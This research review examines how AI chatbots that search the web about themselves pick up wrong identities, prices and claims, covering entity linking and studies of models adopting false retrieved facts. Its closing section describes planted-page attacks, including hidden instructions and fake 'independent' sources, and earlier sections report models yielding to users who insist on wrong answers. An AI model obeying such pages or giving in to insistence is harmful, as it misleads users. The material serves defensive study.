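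These results suggest that what a model finds in a search does not always replace what it says about itself. Grok 4 and Bard adopted what they found, but Variengien's models mostly did not. One possible reason is that Grok 4 had no surname to conflict with the search result, while Variengien's models already had a family name and a rough idea of their abilities. The experiments differed in too many other ways to confirm this.

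Models may also differ in how readily they accept outside information. The Stochastic Parrot asked models for their name and developer, showed them a record of which model had served the reply, and then asked again. When the record was a fake that named DeepSeek V4 Pro, GPT-6 Sol accepted it in all three sessions, while Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro kept their correct answers in all three. Three sessions are too few to rank the models. The test also involved no search, and a routing record is better evidence than a web page would be because it is supposed to describe the current conversation, so accepting the fake was an understandable mistake. In the same test, MiniMax M3 named itself correctly all 28 times, a day after it had given three different wrong identities in three attempts.

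### Four kinds of error

Namesake, version and stand-in errors all come from information about the wrong subject. A false-claim error comes from untrue information, and can happen even when the page is about exactly the right model.

| Self-search | What it found | Answer | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bard on its closure | A joke about Bard's future | Already shut down | False-claim |
| Grok 4 on its surname | A meme about Grok 3's posts | "Hitler" | Version and false-claim |
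| Grok 4 Heavy on its surname, later | Posts about its own answers | "Hitler" | False-claim |
| Grok 4 on the conflict, Willison's run | Musk's views | "Israel" | Stand-in |
| Grok 4 on the conflict, other user's run | Pages about Grok's past statements | "Palestine" | Probably version |

None of these is a namesake error, and no published case from 2025 or 2026 appears to show a model searching for itself and adopting facts about a namesake. Chatbots do mix up identities when answering questions about other people and companies. *Accurate Facts Can Still Produce A False AI Answer* (Forrester, 2026) calls this entity conflation and reports that two German courts now treat AI answers as the platform's own speech.

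AI models may rarely mistake a namesake for themselves when they search, because so much has been written about the best-known models and because a query such as "Claude Opus 5.5" has few other meanings. Less famous models are more likely to make this mistake. For example, a search for Perceptron Mk1 could easily return pages about the Mark I Perceptron, an image-recognition machine that the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt demonstrated in 1960.

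The published cases are also a skewed sample. Thousands of people notice when a chatbot calls itself Hitler, but when one quotes the price of a neighbouring release instead of its own, the answer looks right and the user has no reason to post a screenshot.

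## Matching a model's name to the right entity

When a chatbot quotes the price of a neighbouring release, it may have found an accurate page but misjudged which model the page describes. Entity linking is the study of how to match a name to the right entity. Researchers have mostly applied it to people, places and organisations, but the same methods work for AI models, and many findings about which names a program gets wrong also apply.

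### How a linker chooses

A simple entity linker works in five steps:

1. It finds a name in a text. Researchers call each such use of a name a mention.
2. It lists the candidates, usually by looking the name up in an encyclopedia or database.
3. It scores each candidate by multiplying how popular that meaning of the name is by how well the surrounding words fit it.
4. It divides each score by the total, so that the shares add up to 100%.
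5. It picks the candidate with the largest share, or makes a no-match decision if that share is below a threshold.

Steps 3 and 4 amount to one formula:

p(e | m, c) ∝ p(e | m) × p(c | e)

Here m is the mention, c is the context (the surrounding words) and e is one of the candidates. The prior, p(e | m), is the share of uses of the name that refer to e. A programmer can estimate it by counting how often Wikipedia links with that wording lead to e. The context fit, p(c | e), is the probability of finding these words in a text about e. The sign ∝ means "is proportional to", and dividing each product by their total turns the products into probabilities. The formula follows from Bayes' rule if, for a given entity, the surrounding words do not depend on which name the writer uses for it.

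Suppose a page contains the sentence "Gemini's API now accepts longer inputs". All the numbers in this example are invented.

| Candidate | Prior | Context fit | Product | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google's AI models | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.3000 | 96.8% |
| Zodiac sign | 0.25 | 0.01 | 0.0025 | 0.8% |
| Cryptocurrency exchange | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.0075 | 2.4% |

The Gemini cryptocurrency exchange fits better than the zodiac sign because an exchange can also have an API. But Google's Gemini models have the highest prior and the best fit, so the linker can choose them with confidence.

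Next, the linker has to choose between a version of Gemini that Google has just released and its predecessor. Almost everything on the web about Gemini concerns the predecessor, so its prior is 0.95 and the new version's is 0.05. The context fits the new version twice as well, at 0.6 against 0.3, perhaps because it mentions a feature that Google has improved. Multiplying each prior by its fit gives 0.03 for the new version and 0.285 for the predecessor, so the new version's probability is only 9.5%. Because the predecessor's prior is 19 times as high, the context would have to fit the new version 19 times as well to make the two equally likely.

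An exact identifier can provide that much evidence. If the query contains the new version's full identifier, the fits might be 0.95 for the new version and 0.01 for its predecessor. The products are 0.0475 and 0.0095, so the new version has a probability of 83%. Ordinary context shows that "Gemini" means an AI model, but rarely which version, because pages about two versions of the same model use nearly the same words.

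Recent linkers use neural networks to compute a single score from the name and the context, instead of separate numbers for the prior and the fit. Popularity still influences the score because popular entities appear more often in the training text.

### When no candidate is right

The threshold in step 5 can fail because the shares add up to 100% even when every candidate fits badly. Suppose the page is about Project Gemini, NASA's crewed spaceflight programme of the 1960s, which is not on the list of candidates. The fits might be 0.002 for Google's models and 0.001 for each of the other two. Multiplying gives three tiny numbers, but Google's models still get 75% of their total.

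One solution is to add "none of these" as a fourth candidate. If it has a prior of 0.05 and a fit of 0.1, and the other priors shrink by 5% to make room, its probability is 77% on the NASA page and under 2% on the page about Google's API. These numbers are also invented, and in practice the fit of "none of these" is hard to set because it has to describe every text about anything not on the list.

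*Select, Don't Train* (Polat, Daza and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two situations that call for a no-match decision. The right entity may be missing from the database, or it may be in the database but missing from the candidates that the search returned. Both can happen when an AI model searches for itself. On release day, there may be no independent page about the model, in which case searching again can't help. A month later, there may be several pages that rank below the results the model reads, and another search might find them.

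How sure a linker should be depends on how the match will be used. *Entity Binding Failures in Tool-Augmented Agents* (2026), a set of tests for agents that act on files, tickets and accounts, grades tasks by the harm of choosing the wrong entity. It rates opening the wrong document as low risk and deleting the wrong one as critical. By that standard, an agent could accept a weaker match when telling a user about its features than when writing a model identifier into a program.

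A linker can decide that no entity matches a name, but that decision does not cover missing facts about an entity. When Grok 4 searched for its surname, it found pages about Grok, so a linker would have had a good candidate even though the surname did not exist.

### Why model names are hard

Developers often name models after ordinary words, such as "opus", "fable" and "sonnet", so a search for the word alone returns pages about music or poetry. They also use one name for several products, so a page about the Claude app's subscription price does not give the price of a Claude model.

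Each model also has several names, such as "Claude Opus 5.5", "Opus 5.5", `claude-opus-5-5` and "Opus". If a linker's database lacks the alias used on a page, the linker may not include the right model among its candidates. Some aliases also change meaning over time. "The latest Opus" refers to whichever version was newest when someone wrote the page, so two pages can use the phrase for different models.

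Developers also release new versions quickly, and few pages cover each one at first, when users are most likely to ask what has changed.

Research papers have similar naming problems. *"PRISM" Is Not All You Need* (2026) found 148 papers named "PRISM", 120 named "TRACE" and 108 named "SAGE", ignoring capitalization. It then searched a collection of 144,523 titles for 1,400 papers with shared names and 1,400 with unique names, matched by year, subject and title length. Each query combined a paper's name with three terms from its abstract. Even so, the success rate was 25.7 percentage points lower for shared names. BM25, a standard formula for ranking documents by keywords, put the right paper first 66.2% of the time when two papers shared the name, and 52.8% when at least 20 did.

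The study counts names with different suffixes as different names, so three related papers on a method called SageAttention do not collide. Neither would "Claude Opus 5" and "Claude Opus 5.5". The results therefore show how much trouble identical names cause, but not how much more trouble comes from different versions of the same model.

### Popular entities and old knowledge

Early linkers relied heavily on counts of how often people used a name for each entity. Around 2020, researchers began to replace these counts with neural networks. BLINK, released in 2020, is a dense linker, meaning that it represents texts as lists of numbers. It converts a mention and its context into one list and each entity's description into another, then shortlists the entities whose lists are closest to the mention's. A slower network reads the mention together with each shortlisted description and chooses one.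 BLINK can link to an entity that was absent from its training data if someone has written a description of it.

GENRE, released in 2021, is a generative linker. It reads the text and generates the entity's title piece by piece, much as a chatbot generates a sentence. It is limited to a fixed list of titles, so if the list is older than Claude Opus 5.5, GENRE can only generate another title.

Neither approach removed the advantage of popular entities. *Evaluating Entity Disambiguation and the Role of Popularity in Retrieval-Based NLP* (2021) introduced AmbER sets, which are groups of queries about entities that share a name. Each query contains enough detail to identify the right entity. Even so, every search program tested was about twice as likely to fetch wrong documents for a less popular entity as for the most popular one with that name.

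AmbER sets test the search, while ShadowLink, from *Robustness Evaluation of Entity Disambiguation Using Prior Probes* (2021), tests which entity the linker chooses. ShadowLink includes entities that are overshadowed by a more popular entity with the same name. Every linker in the study tended to rely on its priors and did much worse on the overshadowed entities. A new model version is in much the same position, because its predecessor shares most of its name and has far more pages about it.

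Priors also go out of date. In the invented example, the new version of Gemini started with a prior of 0.05. If its prior rose to 0.60 as people wrote about it, its probability in the same context would rise from 9.5% to 75%. A linker that still used the old prior would keep choosing the predecessor. If the linker's database were older than the release, the new version's prior would be zero, and the product would be zero however well the context fit.

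*TempEL* (2023) measures this effect with yearly snapshots of English Wikipedia from 2013 to 2022. It separates entities that appear in every snapshot from those that first appear partway through. According to *Neural Approaches to Entity-Centric Information Extraction* (2023), a thesis that includes the TempEL work, accuracy fell continually from earlier to later snapshots. The drop was sharpest for new entities that required knowledge from after the linker's training, such as those connected with COVID-19. A chatbot also needs knowledge from after its training when it links pages to its own release.

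A page's date can offset a misleading prior. A review published before a model's release is very unlikely to describe that model, so its context fit is close to zero no matter how similar the wording is. *It's All About the Confidence* (2026), which links names in historical documents, gives its language model each document's date, language and genre along with the text. A self-search could use dates the same way, although many web pages have no date or show only when someone last edited them.

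### Linkers built on language models

Since 2025, many linkers have used a general language model to choose among the candidates. In Polat and colleagues' system, a search program fetches 16 candidates, then a language model reads the passage and the candidates' descriptions and outputs either one candidate's number or "None of the candidates". The best of several combinations they tested scored 88.5 out of 100 on ZELDA, a collection of nine English test sets, compared with 82.3 for VERBALIZED, a trained dense linker working alone.

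The results for overshadowed entities are the most relevant to model versions. The table shows how often each search program found the right entity, and how well GPT-5.4-mini then chose from that program's results.

| Search program | Right entity ranked first | Right entity in top 16 | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia's own search | 6.4% | 82.5% | 59.7 |
| BM25 on a curated list | 12.3% | 84.0% | 74.8 |
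| VERBALIZED | 66.3% | 95.4% | 83.8 |

Wikipedia's search, the closest of the three to an ordinary web search, hardly ever put an overshadowed entity first but usually had it in the top 16. A chatbot that used only the first result would almost always be wrong about such a name. Reading further down helps, but the quality of the other results matters too. BM25 found the right entity only slightly more often than Wikipedia's search, yet the final score with BM25 was 15 points higher. Polat and colleagues suggest this is because the curated list contained fewer vague or irrelevant candidates.

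They also examined 30 news passages on which the three combinations disagreed. For "England" in a football match report, GPT-5.4-mini repeatedly chose the country, even though the national team was among the candidates. For "Asian Cup", it chose the general page about the tournament over the correct page, which was about the 1996 edition. Claude Opus 5.5 is related to Claude Opus much as an edition is to its tournament, so a similar linker could easily choose a page about the whole tier when the correct page is about one release.

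Language models are weaker at recognizing when none of the candidates is the right entity. When BM25 retrieved the candidates, the right entity was missing in 9.6% of cases. GPT-5.4-mini recognized 45% of these, and when it answered "None of the candidates" it was right 75% of the time. With Wikipedia's search, the right entity was missing in 12.1% of cases, and the model recognized only 29% of them and chose a wrong entity in the rest. The usual scoring encourages this because it counts every refusal as an error. When Polat and colleagues gave credit for correct refusals, the score for BM25 with GPT-5.4-mini rose from 86.3 to 90.7.

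*It's All About the Confidence* uses two prompts. The first asks only whether any candidate matches the mention, and the model must answer "yes" or "no". The second asks for the most likely candidate. A model that has to pick from a list may favour some item on it, and asking the yes-or-no question first could reduce the pressure to pick one.

Extra reasoning helps mainly with unfamiliar names. *When Does Reasoning Help Entity Disambiguation?* (Haffoudhi, Suchanek and Holzenberger, 2026) compared small language models that scored each candidate separately to models that reasoned about ten candidates before choosing one. On Wikipedia-based tests similar to the training data, reasoning corrected 2.9% of the answers and changed 3.0% from right to wrong. On names from fan sites about subjects the training had not covered, such as Star Trek and Lego, it corrected 9.2% and changed 3.2% from right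 to wrong.

On the fan sites, BLINK was right 74.3% of the time. A 26-billion-parameter model that reasoned before answering was right 84.9% of the time, and a 4-billion-parameter model trained on the larger model's reasoning was right 83.7% of the time. Reasoning helped most when the name in the text matched several titles that differed only in an added phrase, where it improved accuracy by 8.7 percentage points. The names of model versions follow the same pattern, with a shared name and a distinguishing suffix. But these figures exclude the 32% of mentions for which the right entity was missing from the candidates, so they don't measure how well a system recognizes that no candidate matches.

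Another approach gives the linker more context. In *Contextual Augmentation for Entity Linking using Large Language Models* (2025), Llama-3-70B writes additional text about each mention before the linker selects an entity. This significantly improved results on kinds of text that the linker had not trained on. It could make results worse for a new AI model, because the training data of the model writing the additional text may cover only the new model's predecessor.

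### Comparing records by their contradictions

Banks face a related problem when they check whether a customer is on a sanctions list. *OpenSanctions Pairs* (Smith, Sesodia and colleagues, 2026) released 755,540 pairs of records from 293 sources, labeled by whether they describe the same person, company or other entity. One pair describes two men named Khalid Mehmood on Pakistan's list of proscribed persons. The records share a name and country but have different national ID numbers and fathers' names. The rule-based program that OpenSanctions used gave the pair a match score of 0.98, close to the maximum.

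Smith and colleagues instead prompted language models to look for contradictions. They told the models to count different ID numbers or dates as evidence of two entities, but not a missing field, and to treat the records as a match if they found no contradiction. GPT-4o scored 99.0 with this prompt and the rules scored 91.3, on a scale that penalizes both missed and false matches. A program that always answered "same" would score 87.0, so the difference is larger than it looks. The rules wrongly matched 14.1% of all pairs, while GPT-4o wrongly matched 0.9%.

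A chatbot could compare a web page with a record of its own name and version in the same way. If the record lists Opus 5.5 and the page is about Opus 5, the chatbot should reject the match. But a page headed "Claude Opus pricing" that gives no version doesn't contradict the record, so the default would accept it. For model names, the chatbot should instead treat the match as undecided when the version is missing.

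The language models also sometimes treated a date or ID number that was off by one as proof of two separate entities, when it was only a typing error. For AI models, a one-digit difference usually means a different release, so a prompt that told the linker to ignore such differences would cause it to confuse different versions.

### Checking, asking and leaving a name unresolved

Several recent systems avoid an early choice between candidates. *MIMEO* (Kassis, 2026) describes a tool that compiles a profile of a named expert from public web pages. To avoid combining two people who share a name, such as an economist and a basketball coach, mimeo runs one web search before collecting sources and asks a language model whether the name is ambiguous. If it is, the user picks the right person. When no user is present, mimeo stops and prints the setting that would resolve the ambiguity.

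A chatbot could check its own query like this before a self-search, but it would need to detect that "Claude Opus price" fits several releases. *Diversity is Not Ambiguity* (2026) studies how to detect ambiguous questions. It classifies those that contain only a shared name as "knowledge-dependent", because recognizing the ambiguity requires knowing which entities share the name. A model with no information about Opus 5.5 may find only one possible meaning.

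Other systems check the search results for ambiguity. *When Search Agents Should Ask* (2026) introduces DiscoBench, a test in which an agent searches for something the question describes only vaguely. One version of the agent's instructions is to answer if the results identify a single entity and to ask the user if they contain several candidates. In a self-search, the user may well have picked the model from a menu and so know the answer. But if every result is about the model's predecessor, the results appear to identify a single entity and the agent has no reason to ask. Mimeo's check has the same weakness because it also depends on a web search.

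An agent can also keep several candidates open and ask the user only when the choice would change the answer. Cheng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Time and Space*, propose this for personal assistants that search a user's messages and documents. In their example, "mom" may mean the user's mother or mother-in-law. The assistant works out an answer for each candidate. It gives the answer if they agree, and otherwise names the candidates and asks which one the user means.

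Suppose a chatbot knows that it is Claude Fable but not whether it is 5.1 or 5.2. If a user asks who developed it, it can say Anthropic, because the answer is the same for both. If the user asks for the API price of a million input tokens, the answer is $10 for one release and $8 for the other, so the chatbot should ask which release the user selected or give both prices. This method requires an answer for every combination of candidates, so two names with three and four candidates require 12 answers. Cheng and colleagues therefore limit it to two ambiguous names. They have built the search part of their system but not the part that keeps track of entities, so there are no results for this method yet.

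*Follow the Entities* (Jeong, Jauhar and colleagues, 2026) tests a more complete system, CorpusMap, which reads a collection of documents in advance and builds a page for each person, project or product that appears in more than one of them. For each name in a document, a language model can link the name to an existing entry, add a new entry or leave the name unresolved. The model's instructions state that a similar name or a high search rank does not prove identity. They require the model to compare its choice with the strongest competing candidate, and to leave the name unresolved if the document doesn't distinguish the two.

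In CorpusMap, the agent that answers questions can follow links from each entity's page to the original documents. Across four GPT models and three sets of questions, this improved answer quality by 6.4 to 11.7 points over searching the documents directly and used 34% to 57% fewer input tokens. The scores measure finished answers, not how often CorpusMap linked a name correctly. CorpusMap also requires an entity to appear in two documents before it gets a page, so a new model would have no page until a second document mentioned it.

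Researchers did not design any of these systems for self-search, so the table's entries are judgments, based on how each system works, about which errors it could catch.

| Design | Namesake | Version | Stand-in | False-claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Check the name before searching, as in Kassis | Yes | If it knows both releases | No | No |
| Ask when results show several candidates, as in *When Search Agents Should Ask* | Yes | If the results cover both releases | No | No |
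| Compare the answers for each candidate, as in Cheng and colleagues | Yes | If both releases are candidates | No | Sometimes |
| Link, add or leave unresolved, as in Jeong and colleagues | Yes | Yes | If the model uses only its own page | No |
| Look for contradictions, as in Smith and colleagues | Yes | If the page gives a version | If it compares the page with the model's record | No |

Most of these checks miss stand-in errors because the linking is correct. Grok 4's search results match its query about Elon Musk, so comparing the two would reveal nothing wrong. The error would show up if the results were compared with a description of Grok, because they are about a person and Grok is software.

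False-claim errors are harder to catch because the page is about the right model. Cheng and colleagues' design also checks for facts that cannot both be true. That check might have flagged the conflict between the joke about Bard's closure and Google's announcement that Bard had just opened, but only if the system had retrieved both. Checking quotations would not have helped, because someone really had posted the joke. Mimeo removes any quotation that it cannot find in the saved source text, which eliminated 41 of 311 in eight runs. Kassis points out that finding the words in a source does not show who said them or whether a claim based on them is true.

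## How models weigh retrieved claims against what they already hold

Search results may describe two things that share a name, or contradict something the model learned in training. Some may come from people who want the model to repeat a falsehood. Most experiments on these problems use questions about subjects other than the model, such as senators, chancellors and consumer products, so applying the findings to what models say about themselves takes some inference.

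### Mixing facts about namesakes

Lee, Ye and Choi (2024), in *AmbigDocs*, tested how models handle documents about different things that share a name. They took names from Wikipedia's disambiguation pages, which list the articles a name could refer to. Language models then wrote questions whose answers differ from article to article. This produced 36,098 questions about 102,624 people, places and other entities. One asks when Senator Grundy served in the US Senate. Felix Grundy served from 1829 to 1838, and Joseph R. Grundy from 1929 to 1930.

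Lee and colleagues sorted the answers into five types. The examples in the table apply their definitions to the question "What does Claude Fable cost per million input tokens?" in a case where one page gives the price of Fable 5.1 and another gives the price of Fable 5.2.

| Type | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | All the answers, each with its entity | Fable 5.1 costs $10 and Fable 5.2 costs $8 |
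| Partial | Some of the answers, each with its entity | Fable 5.2 costs $8 |
| Ambiguous | One answer without its entity | Claude Fable costs $10 |
| Merged | Several answers without their entities | Claude Fable costs $8 or $10 |
| No answer | The model gives none | I could not find a price |

Llama2-7b merged two senators named Grundy into one. It wrote that he served from December 1929 to December 1930 "and again" from 1829 to 1838.

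Given up to five relevant documents, GPT-4 answered 39% of the questions completely and gave merged answers to 21%. GPT-3.5 gave 7% complete and 20% merged answers. All five models did much better with only one of the documents, so the difficulty came from handling several namesakes at once. Adding two worked examples to the prompt raised GPT-4's complete answers to 59% and lowered its merged answers to 13%. These models are several generations old, so the percentages are a poor guide to current models.

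Lee and colleagues treat the complete answer as ideal because the user could mean either senator. A user who asks Claude Fable 5.2 for its price means one release, so a partial answer about that release is better if the model knows which release it is. The ambiguous answer is the most likely to hide a version error, because it gives a real price, $10, without identifying it as Fable 5.1's.

Merging is harder to notice in longer texts. In *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies*, Chiang and Lee (2024) built a dataset called AmbigBio from 500 names, each shared by an average of 4.6 people on Wikipedia. They gave models five retrieved passages for each name and asked for a short biography. Llama-2-13b wrote that Dick Hanley was born in 1936 and died in 1970, combining a swimmer's birth year with the death year of a namesake in American football.

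A common way to score such a text is to break it into single facts and check each one against Wikipedia. The Hanley biography passes this test because every fact in it is true of some Dick Hanley. Chiang and Lee's score adds a condition. It groups the facts that a reader would take to be about one person, matches each group to the best-fitting real person, and counts only the facts that are true of that person:

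score = facts true of the matched person / all facts

Suppose a biography presents ten true facts as one man's life, but seven are about a swimmer and three are about a footballer. Checking each fact separately gives a score of 100%. Chiang and Lee's method matches the biography to the swimmer and gives 70%. Human raters applied both methods to 100 biographies from each of three models.

| Model | Facts checked separately | Facts checked by person |
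|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 98.3% | 92.1% |
| Llama-2-13b | 94.8% | 78.4% |
| Tulu-2-13b | 91.9% | 83.2% |

The two methods rank Llama and Tulu differently. Llama copied more sentences from the passages, which kept its individual facts accurate, while Tulu was better at distinguishing between people. Fame had little influence on whom the models wrote about. When a biography covered only one of several people in the passages, that person had the most-viewed Wikipedia page of the group in 45% to 55% of cases. The popularity bias that affects searches may therefore matter less once the documents are in the model's input.

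A chatbot that checks its self-report one sentence at a time could make the same mistake. If it combines Claude Opus 5's price with Claude Opus 5.5's release date, it will describe a model that doesn't exist, even though a web page supports each sentence.

Newer results suggest that current chatbots read a source well once they have the right one. In *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested six chatbots with web search over 14 days in February 2026, using 2,100 multiple-choice questions drawn from each day's BBC stories in six languages. Four answered more than 90% correctly. Over 70% of the errors came from finding the wrong source or no relevant source. When a chatbot found a correct source, it almost always took the right answer from it.

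The wrong options were close to the right answer, so a chatbot that had read a different article on the same topic would typically choose one of them. Version errors happen in much the same way. But each question had a single intended article, so the test did not require the chatbots to distinguish between entities with the same name. BBC stories are also easy to find. The best systems scored 11–13% lower when they had to answer without a list of options.

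The chatbots did worst in Hindi, with 79% correct, compared with 89–91% in the other languages. For Hindi questions, they cited English Wikipedia more often than any Hindi news outlet. A chatbot asked in Hindi about its own price might rely on an English page that describes another country's terms.

False answers about identity can also make a company liable. A Munich court treated Google's AI Overviews, the summaries shown with its search results, as the company's own words, according to *Google is liable for its AI Overviews, German court rules* (Stanciuc, 2026). *Google pushes back against major Munich court ruling* (So, 2026) adds that the summaries had falsely linked two local publishers to scams. Google said it would appeal, according to Tech Times' *Google Will Appeal a German Ruling That Makes It Legally Liable* (2026).

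An AI summary can produce such a link by merging a company with a similarly named one or by repeating a false page about the right company. If the summary is Google's own content, as the court found, Google would presumably be responsible in both cases. A false self-report would probably lead to a different kind of legal claim, because it usually misleads the operator's own customer and does not defame anyone.

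### When the results contradict the model

Bayes' rule gives a standard for how much a model should revise its confidence in an answer when web pages contradict it. Suppose, for illustration, that the answer in the model's weights starts out nine times as likely to be right as the web's answer, and that each independent page giving the web's answer makes that answer three times as likely relative to the stored one. After one page, the stored answer is still favoured by 3 to 1. After two, the answers are equally likely, and after three, the web's answer is favoured by 3 to 1. The better supported the stored answer is, the more independent pages it should take to overturn it. If the second and third pages copied the first, they add no evidence, and the stored answer is still favoured by 3 to 1.

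In *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, Yang, Song and colleagues (2026) tested 14 models on 418 factual questions, letting them search the web as often as they liked within a limit of ten turns. Before a model saw the results, GPT-5.6-Luna rewrote them to state a false answer, which was the same for every model, and the researchers' software removed any remaining mention of the correct answer.

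Yang and colleagues calculated two rates:

- The adoption rate is how often a model's final answer used the false value, out of all the cases in which that value appeared in its results.
- The override rate is the adoption rate on questions that the model had answered correctly without searching in at least two of three attempts.

They tested three kinds of false value. The examples are for a question about the German chancellor.

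| False value | Example | Adoption rate | Override rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plausible | Olaf Scholz, a former chancellor | 68.0% | 56.4% |
| Invented | Teslan Fengrave | 36.9% | 26.8% |
| Unrelated | 11 | 12.6% | 6.6% |

A predecessor's price would be a plausible value, since it was once the current price for that model family. Grok 4's surname is closer to an invented value, although Grok had no correct surname for it to replace.

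The models adopted plausible false values at rates ranging from 41.1% for Gemini-3.7-flash to 83.4% for GPT-5.4-nano. Yang and colleagues also gave 90 of the questions to GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6. These stronger models adopted the plausible false value in 49% to 59% of cases, and in 33% to 40% of cases where they had answered the question correctly without searching.

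The strength of the model's own belief made some difference. Models adopted false values for 59.7% of the facts that never change and 76.6% of those that change quickly, which they were less likely to know. But when they did know a fact, they replaced it with the false value 53% to 57% of the time, whether or not the fact could change. All 14 models knew without searching that Laika was the first animal to orbit the Earth, yet several accepted Albert II instead. A careful reader would be slower to give up that answer than the name of a current officeholder, since no recent event could have made it wrong.

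The test was harsh because none of the search results contained the right answer. Trusting search is usually sensible, because six of the models answered 94.2% of the questions correctly with unaltered results, while the 14 models averaged 54.7% without searching. On the real web, true and false pages would often appear together. But results about a new model version can be almost as one-sided as the altered ones if nearly every page describes the previous version.

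The models' answers rarely included a warning about the conflict. When Qwen3-235B adopted a plausible false value, its reasoning mentioned a conflict in 59.3% of cases and the correct value in 28.5%, but none of its 670 answers contained a warning. Across all 14 models and all three kinds of false value, 5.3% of the answers that adopted a false value included a warning, and three-quarters of those came from one model, Muse-Glimmer-30B. A user who asks a chatbot for its price may therefore get a figure with no warning, even if the model's reasoning mentioned a different one.

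Labels indicating a source's authority made little difference. Yang and colleagues labelled the false results as coming from Wikipedia, Reuters, Reddit or X and told six models to take the label into account. Average adoption was 72.4% with the Wikipedia label and 71.1% with the X label. Explicit reliability ratings had a slightly larger effect, with adoption at 74.9% for "High" and 70.3% for "Low". Without any label, adoption was 75.4%.

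How the text reached the model mattered somewhat more. When the researchers put the false information directly into the prompt as background documents, average adoption rose to 82.7%. The comparison is imperfect because these models also couldn't search again. Operators do something similar when they automatically insert search results into every prompt.

Instructions helped a little but could also make models doubt correct results. Telling the six models to compare search results with their own knowledge lowered adoption from 75.4% to 67.6%, but also lowered their accuracy with correct results from 94.2% to 90.9%. Telling them to check conflicts with further searches lowered adoption only to 70.0%, with no loss of accuracy. Yang and colleagues also trained three models to prefer answers that resisted false results. The training lowered adoption by at most 4.7 percentage points, and the model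 that improved most lost 1.7 points of accuracy when the results were correct.

### When the model has already given a wrong answer

A model often searches for information about itself after it has already said something mistaken about itself. Suppose a chatbot wrongly tells a user that it costs $10 per million input tokens, and the user asks it to check. That answer is now part of the conversation, so the model has to weigh the search results against it.

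Pagadala, Rao and Ganguly studied this situation in *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?* (November 2026). They asked four open models difficult questions without any documents and recorded the wrong answers. They then asked each question again, with the model's own wrong answer in the conversation and passages containing the right answer. In one version the assistant had stated the wrong answer confidently, and in another the user was certain of it and asked the model to confirm it. The table shows how often the models then answered correctly.

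| Model | No earlier answer | Confident earlier answer | User insists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B | 96.5% | 95.4% | 94.1% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 94.9% | 92.9% | 82.4% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 93.7% | 93.7% | 90.2% |
| Nemotron-3-Nano | 73.2% | 57.2% | 40.3% |

Three of the models nearly always corrected themselves when nobody insisted on the mistake. Nemotron repeated its own confident wrong answer in 27.5% of cases, and it repeated the user's answer in 49.1% of cases where the user insisted. When a user insisted, gpt-oss was more likely to stop answering than to agree. The insisting version changed both the speaker and the request, so the experiment can't show which change had the effect.

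Models repeated their earlier mistakes much more often when the passages were on the right topic but did not contain the answer. Among responses that gave an answer, 81.8% repeated the wrong one the model had confidently given before. Gemma declined to answer in 57.8% of all its responses to such passages, while Nemotron did so in only 0.6%. A model that searches for itself soon after release could easily find passages like these.

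Pagadala and colleagues also let Qwen3.5 and Nemotron run their own searches. Each search returned titles and 500-character previews, and the models had to open a page to read more. When the researchers put a page containing the answer at the top of the first results, the models opened a decisive source in only 36% to 46% of runs. Giving them the decisive passage directly raised accuracy by 51.0 percentage points for Qwen3.5 and 22.4 for Nemotron, compared with giving them a passage that did not settle the question. Even then, Nemotron returned no answer in 19 of 51 runs because it kept searching until it reached its limit. This part of the study used only about 25 questions per model.

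A developer's official price list could fail in the same way. Ranking first in the results doesn't help if the preview omits the price and the model never opens the page.

Across the two studies, one of which supplied false text and the other true text, most of the models readily followed a passage that stated an answer outright, even when it contradicted what they would have answered alone. This helps when the passage is right, as when a model looking itself up replaces an outdated price, but it also makes the model dependent on finding the right page.

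The user's question can introduce a false claim too. Suzgun and colleagues changed details in some of their news questions to make them assume something untrue. Models that scored 88–96% on accurate questions scored 19–70% on these, and the most vulnerable one accepted the invented facts 64% of the time. A chatbot asked "Why did your developer double your price last week?" may therefore search for the reason without first checking that the price changed.

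### Planted pages

Some false pages are deliberate attempts to influence chatbots. Chen, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?*, tested whether such pages could make 13 models recommend a particular product or service. They wrote 44 questions about health, finance, law and consumer technology. For each test, they replaced one or three of the ten search results with fabricated pages, which they did not publish on the web. An attack succeeded if the model's final answer recommended the target.

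Claude Sonnet 4.6 never did so, and GPT-5.4-mini did in 0.8% of cases. Gemini 3 Flash had the highest rate, 31.4%, and the average was 13.4%. These figures assume the attacker has already got a page into the results, so they would overstate how often a page succeeds if it first had to compete for a place there.

The kind of deception mattered as much as the model.

| What the fabricated pages did | Average success |
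|---|---|
| Hid instructions to the model from human readers | 0.3% |
| Hid false facts from human readers | 2.4% |
| Made the claim only in the search preview | 1.2% |
| Posed as one authoritative institution | 14.2% |
| Posed as three independent sources that agreed | 24.8% |
| Combined a supposed authority with two pages citing it | 37.2% |

The models almost always ignored hidden instructions, but they often accepted false evidence. The last row also suggests that authority helps when other pages appear to confirm it, whereas source labels alone had almost no effect in Yang and colleagues' experiment.

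Chen and colleagues examined repetition and position more closely with Gemini 3 Flash. When the fabricated pages looked like independent sources, the success rate rose from 39% with one page to 55% with two and 77% with three. Repeating the same page or moving pages up or down the list made almost no difference. By the Bayesian standard, the model was right to ignore copies but wrong to treat pages by a single author as independent because they looked different. This part of the study covered only one model, so others may behave differently.

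A page's position in the search results therefore seems to matter mainly before the model reads anything. A page that ranks too low never reaches the model, and the model may not open even a highly ranked one. Once the model has several pages in its input, their order appears to matter less than how many sources seem to agree.

Of the failed attacks that combined authority with citations, 15.0% still moved the answer noticeably towards the attacker's aim. On the consumer technology questions, models gave their own manipulated answers an average credibility score of 0.61 out of 1, while a separate AI judge gave them 0.30. Asking a chatbot to review what it has said about itself would therefore be a weak safeguard against planted pages.

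A new model's name may be an easy target for such pages. The study did not test this, but its results suggest why:

1. Few independent pages describe a new model, so three fabricated ones could be most of what a search returns.
2. Three pages that appear to agree were enough to persuade Gemini 3 Flash in 77% of cases.
3. The model's weights may contain nothing about its own release that would contradict them.
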